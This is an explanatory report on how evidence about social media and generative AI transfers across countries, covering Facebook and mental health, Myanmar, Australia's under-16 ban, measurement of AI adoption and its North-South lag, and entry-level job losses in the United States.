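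Until September 2006 Facebook was open mainly to students. It let in colleges a few at a time, partly because it had too few servers and partly to seem exclusive, and students needed an email address from one of those colleges to join. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this staggered arrival as a natural experiment in *Social Media and Mental Health*. They worked out when Facebook reached 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, and matched the dates to more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

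Their method compares changes instead of levels. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 25% of students at one college are depressed before Facebook arrives and 29% are a year later. At a college still waiting for Facebook, the share rises from 25% to 27%. Whatever raised depression by 2 points at the waiting college probably did the same at the other one, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the remaining 2 points:

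effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change at colleges that did not)

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to an increase of about 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. The effect was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job. The harm was larger for students who had more reason to feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or came from poorer families. Facebook also changed what students believed about their peers' drinking, which fits the idea that it made them compare their social lives unfavourably with others'.

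Facebook opened to selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. The method subtracts fixed differences like this one, but its estimate would be biased if mental health at those colleges was also getting worse faster for other reasons. Braghieri and colleagues therefore also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, whose time with Facebook differed because they had enrolled in different years. If anything, the harm grew with exposure over the two and a half years they could follow. They caution that the result covers college students and an early version of the site, and is not direct evidence about later features.

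A government abroad could not have waited for this result, but the earlier evidence was too thin to satisfy a cautious health ministry. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2013), in *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*, texted people five times a day for two weeks and found that the more they used Facebook, the worse they felt at the next text. Across 72 countries with data, the average share of people aged 13 to 34 who used Facebook every day rose from 4% in 2008 to 70% in 2019. Confirming the American effect took about 18 years, far longer than any of these countries' usage lags, so the usable warning time was negative almost everywhere.

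### Looking for the same harm elsewhere

Vuorre and Przybylski (2023), in *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, compared Facebook's counts of its users with the answers of 946,798 people in the Gallup World Poll, a yearly survey that covers most of the world. They found no sign of widespread harm.

People in countries with more Facebook users were more satisfied with life, but those countries were also richer, so that comparison is weak evidence. Comparing each country with itself over time is more useful. In years when the share of the population using Facebook daily was 10 percentage points higher, people reported about 0.3 points more positive experiences and 0.3 points fewer negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100. Life satisfaction hardly changed. The links were, if anything, slightly more favourable for people under 35 than for older people,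 and they were not clearly harmful in any country.

The two studies conflict less than this apparent failure of transfer suggests. The typical spread in life satisfaction within a country is about 2 steps on Gallup's 0-to-10 ladder, or 20 points out of 100. If Facebook did as much harm everywhere as it did at American colleges, it would lower life satisfaction by 0.085 × 20, or 1.7 points, once about 85% of people had joined. That is a fall of 0.02 points for each extra percentage point of users. Vuorre and Przybylski estimate a rise of 0.01, with a range from −0.02 to 0.04. Harm of the American size is therefore at the very edge of their range for life satisfaction, and it is harder to reconcile with their figures for positive and negative experiences.

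A within-country experiment and a cross-country correlation can disagree even if both are sound. Facebook spread in the same years as smartphones, and while incomes were rising in many countries. Those changes may have made people happier by enough to hide a small harm. Vuorre and Przybylski adjust for a steady trend in each country, but Facebook use also rose steadily, so the adjustment removes much of the variation that could reveal an effect in either direction. They say that their results are not causal.

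The American comparison is also limited, because comparing one college with another cannot detect an effect Facebook had on all of them at once. It covers people aged about 18 to 22, while Vuorre and Przybylski's younger group runs from 15 to 34, so a harm confined to students would look smaller in their average. The effect may also differ between countries. A student in Ohio might have used Facebook to see parties she had missed, while a mother in the Philippines might use it mainly to keep in touch with a daughter working abroad.

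At least one study found something similar in another rich country. Braghieri and colleagues cite research by Donati and co-authors, who found that access to high-speed internet increased mental disorders among young adults in Italy. The evidence in the *World Happiness Report 2024*, which also uses the Gallup poll, is more mixed. The report ranked the United States 62nd in the world for the happiness of people under 30 and 10th for people over 60. Young people had become less happy than the old in North America but were much happier than the old in Central and Eastern Europe. Young people in both regions use social media heavily. If it is making young Americans unhappy, something in Lithuania, which ranked first for the under-30s, is offsetting or preventing that effect.

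Political effects offer a better test of transfer, because mobile internet reached different parts of the same country at different times. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup answers from 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of government fell as 3G reached a region. The study compares regions that got 3G with others in the same country that had not, which is close to the college design on a world scale.

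Approval of the government fell only where the government did not censor the internet. It fell more where the government censored newspapers and television, probably because people then learned more from their phones that was new to them. A forecast based on freer countries would therefore have wrongly predicted a loss of trust in a country with a censored internet, and the average loss would have been too low a forecast for a country with a free internet and a censored press.

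It is also unclear whether this loss of trust is a harm. Guriev and his co-authors found that news of real corruption, including the Panama Papers leak of offshore accounts, raised people's perception of corruption more in regions with 3G. In those cases people trusted their governments less because they knew more about them. The researchers also found that in Europe 3G reduced the vote for governing parties and increased it for populist opposition parties, but not for other opposition parties. People will disagree about whether that change is harmful.

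### Myanmar

The worst harm tied to social media happened in Myanmar, which adopted it late. Under military rule, a SIM card there had cost hundreds of dollars. In 2014, two foreign phone companies entered the market and sold SIM cards for about $1.50. Myanmar went from fewer than 3 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2011 to about 90 in 2016, which took the United States about 20 years. Most of the new users went online by smartphone, and for many of them Facebook was the only part of the internet they used.

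In August 2017, after insurgents attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide. It described Facebook as useful to people spreading hatred and called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

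The mission did not claim to know how much of the violence Facebook caused. It wanted an independent inquiry into that, and regretted that the company could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar. Violence in the same region drove about 140,000 people from their homes in 2012, when hardly anyone there was online, which is a reason for caution about blaming Facebook. But there is causal evidence from elsewhere that platforms can increase attacks on minorities. Braghieri and colleagues cite two studies that used the same kind of staggered platform spread as their own study and found that Twitter and the Russian network VK each increased hate crimes.

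Facebook commissioned an assessment from the consultancy BSR, which published *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* in November 2018. BSR concluded that the platform had become useful to people who wanted to incite violence, and Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. BSR also described how Myanmar differed from the countries where Facebook first became popular. Many users had little experience of judging what they read online, the law gave weak protection to minorities, and most people typed Burmese in a non-standard font encoding that was hard for software to read.

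Facebook had few reviewers who could read Burmese. According to *Hatebook*, a Reuters investigation by Steve Stecklow (2018), the company had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. By mid-2018, ten months after the Rohingya exodus began, it had about 60, mostly through a contractor in Kuala Lumpur. That was one reviewer for every 300,000 of Myanmar's 18 million users. Reuters still found more than a thousand posts, comments and images on the site attacking Rohingya or other Muslims.

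Facebook had warnings two to four years before the massacres, which was long enough to hire people who could read Burmese. Stecklow reports that Aela Callan, an Australian journalist, raised the problem with a senior Facebook executive in November 2013. In July 2014 a false rape accusation against a Muslim teashop owner spread on Facebook in Mandalay, and two people died in the riots that followed. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, went to Facebook's headquarters and compared the platform's likely role to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide.

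None of them came from a lead country. Americans had used Facebook for a decade by then, but they worried mostly about privacy, bullying and mood. An official in Myanmar who studied the American record in 2014 would not have found a case of an army using the site to turn the public against a minority. The studies of VK and Twitter came out after the Rohingya had fled. Facebook was much the same product in both countries, but Myanmar had an army that already wanted to drive out a minority, and a public with few other sources of news.

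Even a perfect forecast would have been of limited use to Myanmar's government, because its own army was spreading the hatred. Paul Mozur of *The New York Times* reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 military personnel had worked on a covert Facebook operation, partly through pages that posed as fan sites for pop stars and celebrities. Only Facebook had both a reason to act and the means to do so. On the day the UN mission announced its findings, the company removed accounts and pages with almost 12 million followers in total, including the commander-in-chief's.

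Myanmar's experience was a warning for other countries, but Facebook did not fully heed it. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, told the US Senate that its ranking of posts was fanning ethnic violence in Ethiopia. Like Myanmar, Ethiopia was a poor country in civil war where Facebook had few people who knew the local languages.

### Australia's minimum age

Rich countries have worried more about children, and they have mostly acted at about the same time. In November 2024, Australia's parliament passed a law requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers ten services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty.

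The case for the law rested more on exposure than on measured effects. A government-commissioned study had found that 96% of Australians aged 10 to 15 used social media and about 70% had seen harmful content, according to the editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Evidence that social media causes mental illness in children that young was weaker. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that overviews of the research find only small associations.

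Early reports on Australia's under-16 social media law were too favourable. In June 2026 the Malaysian newspaper article *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (The Star, 2026) gave the regulator's figures, a drop in account ownership from 49.7% to 31.3%. Seven weeks later the regulator's evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), reported a drop from 52.4% to 42.1% among children aged 10 to 15, a fall of 20%. A minister in another country relying on the June figures would have thought the law about twice as effective as the evaluation found.

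Fewer accounts did not mean much less use. The share of children who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, as Xinhua reported in *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Half of the children who still had an account told eSafety that the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Another 18% said it had guessed their age wrong. More than a third had listed themselves as 16 or older, but few had needed a VPN or a parent's help. Some children moved to other services. Pinterest's share rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and use of Reddit, which the law covers, went up as well. (Children's use of AI chatbots, another worry for regulators, did not change significantly, according to Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*.)

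A smaller study in the *British Medical Journal* followed 408 adolescents and found much the same. More than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms three months into the ban, and 15 to 19% of the adolescents had used a fake account, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use stayed flat at ages 12 to 13, fell slightly at 14 to 15 and rose among those over 16. The law does not apply to the oldest group, so if use among 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have risen too, the law had somewhat more effect than the small fall suggests.

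Most children told eSafety that their wellbeing had changed little or not at all, but this isn't evidence that social media is harmless. If the American college estimate applies here, a fall in use of 4.4 points out of 86 should improve mental health by about 0.004 standard deviations. A survey of 1,000 people can't reliably detect a change much smaller than 0.1 standard deviations. The law would have to remove far more children from the platforms before anyone could tell whether doing so helps.

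A change in what children believe about each other may matter more. The share who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought that kids without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. A child who quits loses less contact with friends if those friends quit too, which is the main argument for a law over advice to parents. However, the share of parents who were unaware that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

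Enforcement has since become stricter. The government announced in June that it would double the maximum fine, and in October that it would sue the companies behind five platforms, according to the article *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026) in The News International. In November the High Court heard two constitutional challenges to the law, one from Reddit (McGuirk, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Meta says it removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). The number of children affected may be lower, since one child may have had several accounts.

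### Whether other countries waited

They did not, and by July 2026 more than 20 countries had taken or proposed similar steps. In September the news agency AFP counted seven with measures in place or set to begin (Ayobami, 2026, *Countries move to ban social media for children*). The table lists some of the announcements alongside what was known about Australia at the time.

| Announced | Where | Proposed limit | Start | Australian evidence by then |
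|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Denmark | Under 15, several platforms | Not set | None; the law had not taken effect |
| Early April 2026 | Greece | Under 15 | January 2027 | The regulator's first compliance report, days old |
| June 2026 | United Kingdom | Under 16 | Not set | Compliance report only |
| June 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Under 15 | About a year later | Compliance report only |
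| September 2026 | European Union | Under 13, with supervised access until 15 | Not set | The *BMJ* study and eSafety's three-month evaluation |

Britain announced its plan on 15 June (ABC News, *The UK is banning children's social media use*, 2026), ten days before the *BMJ* study came out and six weeks before eSafety's evaluation. Tusing's *UAE bans social media for under-15s* (2026) reported the Emirati ban three days after Britain's announcement. The compliance report available to both governments was discouraging, showing that about seven in ten children still held accounts on the main platforms. That figure must refer to children who had accounts before the law, since eSafety later found that only 42% of all children had one.

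The EU saw Australia's first results before it made its proposal, and it chose a lower age than Australia's. It had been working on the question for months, though, so the results may have had little to do with its choice. Some places were not following Australia. China has restricted minors' use of social media in stages since 2019. Brazil chose in March 2026 to link the accounts of under-16s to their parents' accounts, and California passed a law in September that bans addictive features for under-16s but not the platforms themselves.

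As with M-Pesa, governments copied a measure, here Australia's ban on social media for children, before anyone knew whether it worked. Moving early is easier to defend in this case, because if social media does harm children, more of them are harmed each year that governments wait. The law is also popular, with about two-thirds of Australian parents in favour both before and after it began. But a government that moves this early can learn only how to write a ban, since it's too soon to know whether one is worth having.

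Countries that adopt rules later can still use Australia's experience to design better ones. The three-month results show that platforms left many existing accounts unchecked, so these countries can require age checks on those accounts from the first day. They can also decide in advance what to do about the services that children move to.

Evidence on mental health will take longer. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that will survey young adolescents four times. eSafety is collecting its 12-month data now and took about four months to publish the last round, so the new results should appear around April 2027. Greece's ban will have started by then. The Emirates would get the results just before its ban begins, and Sweden, where a government commission has proposed a ban on under-15s by early 2028, would have most of a year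 to read them.

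## How far countries lag in using generative AI

ChatGPT has been open to almost anyone with an internet connection since November 2022, except in a few countries such as China, whereas Facebook took years to spread from American colleges to the rest of the world. The lag in generative AI is therefore mostly in use rather than access. Microsoft estimates that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North (its group of richer economies) and 16.2% in the Global South (its group of poorer ones) used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That puts the South roughly two years behind, but the data are only good enough to place the lag firmly between 1 and 3.5 years.

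### How researchers count AI users

Nobody counts AI users directly in every country. Microsoft has the widest estimate, and its researchers Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how they make it:

share using AI = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer or tablet) × (adjustment for phones)

The first term comes mainly from Windows computers that send usage data to Microsoft. The researchers look for visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They leave out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use a month, because these people may do most of their browsing on another device, and including them would make AI use look too low.

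The phone adjustment is the weakest step. Suppose 10% of a country's working-age people use AI on a computer, and the country gets 1.5 times as much web traffic from phones as from computers. The method assumes that AI use follows the same pattern, so 15% use it on a phone. It also assumes that the two groups overlap only by chance, so it subtracts 1.5 points for people counted twice and arrives at a total of 23.5%. But if everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the true figure would be 15%. The error is likely to be largest in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone.

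In parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to share their data. Misra and colleagues adjust for this by combining the local rate of AI use with the world average, giving the average more weight where fewer people share. For example, if a country's sharing rate is half the average, and 40% of the users who share data use AI against 20% worldwide, the method gives 30%. This pulls estimates for countries with high use down towards the average, so Europe's lead over poorer regions is probably larger than it appears in the published figures.

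Many poor countries have no estimate of their own. Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger are all listed at 8.71% in the country table because Microsoft has too little data on each and uses a regional average. Tanzania, Uganda and Ethiopia share another average. These figures therefore cannot show whether Nigeria is ahead of Niger, let alone how many years it trails France. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also warns about Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft has little data too. The 19 services do not include Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China.

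The World Bank has instead ranked countries by visits to ChatGPT per internet user. Misra and colleagues point out that this puts Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis near the top, probably because a few heavy users can dominate the traffic of a very small country. The measure also leaves out the third of the world's people who are not online, so it makes AI use look more common than it is in countries with few internet users.

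AI companies know what people use their products for, which Microsoft's figures do not show. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes an index based on samples of about a million conversations. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), uses the index's data for the 117 countries with enough conversations for a breakdown by task. The data leave out China, where Anthropic does not operate, and Claude's users have included an unusually large number of programmers.

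OpenAI has many more users than Anthropic, but its records have a similar gap. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Counting only ChatGPT accounts would make these countries look much further behind than they are.

Researchers can ask people directly about their AI use, but few surveys cover poor countries. Misra and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT, and say that comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States. The 23% includes anyone who has ever tried ChatGPT, so it can't be compared with Microsoft's share of current users. They also cite a McKinsey survey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one part of the business, which includes companies where most staff never use it. Fan and Nguyen cite a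 survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which can't show how far poorer countries trail.

Microsoft's estimate is therefore the only usable basis for a lag in years, although it is least reliable where the lags are longest.

### The gap between North and South

Microsoft released its second-quarter figures for 147 economies on 21 September 2026. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported them in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The earlier figures in this table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

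| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in adoption between the North and the South has widened in percentage points in every period, but it has not grown much in relative terms. Over the whole series, the North's rate of use has been about 1.75 to 1.79 times the South's. Microsoft and the newspapers present the widening gap in points as a growing divide. Microsoft wrote in May that adoption in the North was growing more than twice as fast as in the South. That is true in percentage points, with a gain of 2.8 against 1.3, but relative to where each started, the North grew by 11% and the South by 9%.

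Internet access accounts for about half of the difference in AI use between the North and the South. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the North are online and 65.7% in the South. Among people online, the North's rate of AI use is about 1.3 times the South's, compared with 1.8 times overall. Differences in digital skills may explain some of the rest, since 70.1% of people in the North have basic ones and 48.2% in the South. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak electricity supply, management and institutions as causes.

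Misra and colleagues argue that the main barrier is access, not lack of interest. Among countries that have their own estimates, 23% of people online use AI in the 15 with the lowest internet access, compared with 20% elsewhere. In Zambia the figure is 34% and in Pakistan 33%. I would not take those numbers literally. The method sets a minimum of 10% for the share of people with a computer, which raises the estimate for the poorest countries, and dividing by a small online population raises it again. By the same arithmetic, 55% of internet users in Burundi, where income per person is $193 a year, use AI, a higher share than in France. People who are online in a poor country also tend to be richer and better educated than those who are not, so the next people to connect may use AI less.

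Richer countries tend to use AI more. Misra and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and the share of people using AI, where 1 would mean that the richer of any two countries always used it more. But income itself may not be the cause. Fan and Nguyen find that richer countries get more value from AI relative to GDP, but this link disappears once they account for how ready a country's regulation is for AI and for other features, such as the size of its service sector. They acknowledge that the link may disappear because rich countries also tend to have ready regulators, and that 86 countries are too few to separate the two effects.

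### The lag in years

The South's usage lag is the time since the North was at 16.2%, the South's current level. The North was already at 22.9% in the first half of 2025, so the South is at least 13 months behind. The lag is at most about three and a half years, because ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

Microsoft's growth figures give a slightly tighter limit on the lag. Between October 2024 and the second half of 2025, the number of users grew by 35% worldwide and by 25% in the United States. This implies that about 12% of the world's working-age people and 23% of Americans were using AI in October 2024. If the North's rate was already 1.75 times the South's, it was about 18%, which would put the South at least 19 months behind.

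Generative AI use in the North rose 5.9 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, or about 5.2 points a year. If it had always grown at that rate, it would have passed 16.2% around the start of 2024, which makes the lag 2.4 years. But it would also have started from zero in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Use must have grown faster in the first years than it does now, so the North probably reached 16.2% later than this estimate implies.

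We could also draw the line from zero at ChatGPT's launch to 22.9% in the first half of 2025. The North then passes 16.2% in July 2024, a lag of 1.8 years. This method accounts for the launch date, but it assumes that use grew by the same amount every month, which is rare for new technologies. An error of two percentage points in the South's share would change either estimate by a few months. About two years is a reasonable guess, but a government that needs a safe number should use one year.

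Some pairs of countries need no extrapolation, because Microsoft recorded the leader at about the level the follower has now reached. This table's figure for Japan comes from the Chinese news site Ifeng, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Follower in the second quarter of 2026 | Country that was there earlier | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, 31.4% | United States, 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026 | 3 months |
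| Germany, 32.3% | Switzerland, 32.4% in the first half of 2025 | 13 months |
| United States, 33.0% | Canada, 33.5% in the first half of 2025 | 13 months |
| South Korea, 40.6% | France, 40.9% in the first half of 2025 | 13 months |
| Japan, 24.7% | United States, about 25% in January 2025 | 16 months |

Most of these lags are about a year, which is very short compared with Spain's 13-year lag in personal computers.

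### Which country is the leader

The United States built most of the leading AI systems, and researchers have studied their effects there more than anywhere else, but it ranked 21st by the share of people using them in the second quarter of 2026. MediaPost's title *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) is a little misleading, since the country's ranking didn't change but its share of users rose by 1.7 percentage points in the quarter, compared with 1 point worldwide.

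The United Arab Emirates ranked first in generative AI use at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%, Ireland at 49.9%, France at 49.6% and Norway at 49.4%, according to a September 2026 report by the Thai news site RYT9. Al Bayan also reports 73.3% for the Emirates, while Ifeng reports the first-quarter figure of 70.1%.

Microsoft attributes the Emirates' lead to planning, noting that the country appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. It also cites a 2025 survey in which about 67% of people there trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Neither fact proves that policy caused the lead. The Emirates and Singapore are small and rich and have many foreign workers, so findings from even a careful study of AI's effects there might not apply well to Brazil or Indonesia.

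Measuring adoption by the value of the work people do with AI changes the ranking of countries and shows a far wider gap between rich and poor. Fan and Nguyen estimated how much working time AI saves in each country and valued it at local wages. The saving is 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. The richest group is therefore about 40 times ahead of the poorest on this measure, whereas the North leads the South by a factor of less than two when users are counted.

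The true difference is probably smaller than 40 times. Fan and Nguyen scale up from Claude to all chatbots by assuming that each country's share of all AI use is the same as its share of Claude conversations. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, so African countries' share of all AI use is probably larger than their share of Claude's. Claude also guessed the time savings itself. For a typical request to modify software, it estimated that a person would need 3.5 hours alone and 18 minutes with AI. The worldwide total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion a year, depending on the assumed size of the market.

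Which country leads depends on the effect in question. An education ministry worried about homework should look at the countries where the most pupils use chatbots, which may rank far from the top for use among working-age adults. For effects on office work, the share of people who have used AI matters less than how much work firms give it, and there is no good cross-country measure of that. If the share of people is the right measure, Norway and Singapore lead in AI as Germany and Japan did in industrial robots, but the best-known evidence on the effects of robots came from a country that adopted them later.

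### What people use it for

Two countries can have the same share of people using generative AI but use it for quite different things. In Anthropic's data, people in poorer countries use Claude relatively more for coding and schoolwork, while use in richer countries is spread over more kinds of work. Fan and Nguyen found that American use covered software, business, office work, healthcare and education, whereas Indian use clustered in software and science.

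They turned this into a single number, the AI concentration index, which measures whether the time that AI saves goes mostly to highly paid occupations:

index = (2/μ) × sum over occupations of g × (R − ½) × e

Here g is an occupation's share of all the time AI saves in the country, e is its share of workers, and R is its wage rank in the country, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). μ is the sum of g × e, which keeps the index between −1 and 1. In Fan and Nguyen's example, three occupations each employ a third of workers. The lowest-paid accounts for 10% of the time savings, the middle one for 20% and the best-paid for 70%, so the index is 0.4.

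The index was 0.49 in the United States in February 2026, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. Fan and Nguyen conclude that in most poor countries AI benefits a small group of professionals. In Tanzania, professionals make up less than 5% of workers but get almost all of the time savings.

Tanzania's higher index is a fair description of who benefits, but it is weak evidence that Tanzanians use AI differently. If one occupation gets all of the time savings, the index equals 2R − 1, where R is that occupation's position in the wage ranking. American professionals are 23% of workers, and the middle of the group is about 77% of the way up the ranking. If they got all of the time savings, the American index would be 0.53. The actual index is close to that, at 0.49, because they already get 84% of the savings. Tanzania's index is twice as high mainly because it has so few professionals.

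Anthropic's privacy rules probably push the index up further in poor countries. If too few people in a country use Claude for a task, the company hides that task. Mostly for this reason, 29% of conversations in the country data have no task attached. In a country with few users, this hides almost every task except the most common. Of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, 20 had no change in the index because every conversation with a task fell into one group of occupations.

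Use is broadening in more places. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 between November and February. Worldwide, the share of Claude conversations about programming and mathematics fell by 4.9 percentage points in 13 months, while the share for education rose by 4.1 points, sales by 2.7 and office work by 1.6. If use usually shifts in this order, poorer countries may be at an earlier stage of the same path, and the leaders' experience would be more useful to them. However, Fan and Nguyen say the fall in the index could partly come from Claude attracting a wider range of customers, which could happen without any change in how people use AI in general.

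They also found that the index fell faster where English is an official language. They suggest this is because AI systems were trained on those countries' laws, textbooks and business documents in English, and so give better answers across more jobs. The extra fall is about 0.004 every three months, which is too small to matter much yet compared with the difference of 0.49 between Tanzania and the United States.

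### Whether the lags are closing

Whether the South is catching up depends on how use grows from here. If use grows by the same percentage each year in the North and the South, the lag in years stays the same, even though the gap in percentage points widens. If use instead keeps rising by about 5.2 points a year in the North and 2.8 in the South, the lag grows by nearly half a year every year. Four observations over little more than a year aren't enough to tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

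This matters for early warning because the North is now showing the effects of 28.8% use, while the South is at 16.2%. A southern government needs to know when its own country will reach 28.8%. The South as a whole would get there in mid-2029 at its current percentage growth rate, or at the end of 2030 if it keeps adding percentage points at its current pace. That wait of three to four and a half years is longer than the two years by which the South trails today, and a lower ceiling on use would lengthen it. Only 48.2% of people in the South have basic digital skills, so unless more people acquire them, the South cannot get near the level of use that the Emirates have already passed.

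But use can also jump. In the first half of 2025, South Korea's usage rate was 25.9%, slightly below the 26.3% in the United States. By the second quarter of 2026, South Korea had reached 40.6% and the United States 33.0%. At its pace over the past year, the United States would need about 15 months to reach the Korean level, so South Korea went from slightly behind to more than a year ahead in about 13 months.

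Microsoft attributes the Korean jump to government policy, a craze for AI-generated pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and chatbots' better Korean. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16 points, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100, all within about three years. The craze was luck, but the language gains are more likely to recur elsewhere. Microsoft reports that use in Japan rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 as performance in Japanese improved. A single new model may be enough to cause a similar jump in countries whose languages the systems still handle badly.

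Price can have a similar effect. After DeepSeek launched its free chatbot in January 2025, the share of working-age people in China using AI rose from 8% to 20% within the year, while the American share stayed near 25%. India has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people, so a similar 12-point rise there would add almost 3 points to the South's average, as much as the region now gains in a year.

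## Whether the fall in entry-level jobs in the United States appears elsewhere

Most rich countries trail the leaders in generative AI by only about a year, so almost as soon as the American fall in entry-level jobs was documented, researchers abroad could look for a similar one. They found a smaller fall in Sweden and none in Finland. In Norway the result depends on which ages they count. In Denmark young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI weakened, but no more at firms that had adopted chatbots than at firms that hadn't. Economists also disagree about how much of the American fall AI caused, so it isn't clear what researchers should look for in other countries.

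### What the American payroll records show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at American firms that use ADP for payroll. They keep the same firms throughout so that jobs at new ADP customers aren't counted as new jobs. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, measured by how many of an occupation's tasks a chatbot could help someone finish in half the time.

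Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The 19% gap follows from these two figures:

gap = 1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

Exposed jobs for young people have therefore shrunk by 11%, and growth in other jobs accounts for the rest of the gap. The same people may be behind some of both changes, since a graduate who can't find work in an accounts office and takes a warehouse job lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in the others. Across all occupations, employment of this age group fell by only 1.9%.

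Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of economy-wide job losses. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, as German factories did when they installed robots, but didn't dismiss more of them. Base pay hardly changed.

The pattern also fits how people use AI in each occupation. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the chatbot. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 10% more in occupations where users handed over tasks one standard deviation more often. There was no such link in occupations where people mostly work alongside the chatbot.

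### Other explanations for the American gap

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. The risk in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after the launch. Once they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, accounting for the period after the launch added almost no explanatory power.

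Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other occupations, such as those in construction. When they control for that sensitivity, their estimate for young workers moves from −17.9% to −17.8%. They concede that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and fits construction and manufacturing better than office work. Their stronger argument is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

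Unemployment claims also measure this effect poorly, because graduates who were never hired usually can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues' data on 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles provide stronger evidence. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, but the gap appeared months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have started it.

In the payroll data, exposed occupations had also gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020, during a pandemic boom, and have since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the first 13 points of that fall as a reversal of the boom, complete by the time ChatGPT appeared, and the remaining 17 as a new decline. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, they accept that part of the early decline has other causes. After they control for anything that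 affects a whole firm at once, the fall becomes significant only in 2024.

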